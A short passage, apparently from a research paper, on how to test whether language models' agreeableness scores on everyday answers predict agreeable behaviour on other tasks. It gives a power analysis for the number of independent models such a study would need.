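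None of these studies scored uninstructed models' everyday answers for agreeableness and then checked whether the higher-scoring models behaved more agreeably elsewhere. Researchers could test this by scoring answers to one set of prompts, counting how often each model shows 20 kinds of agreeable behaviour on different tasks, and correlating the scores with the counts across models. They would need about 190 independent models for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2 with a single behaviour, and Zierahn and colleagues could find only 49 families. They would need only about 30 for the same chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 with the average of all 20 behaviours.
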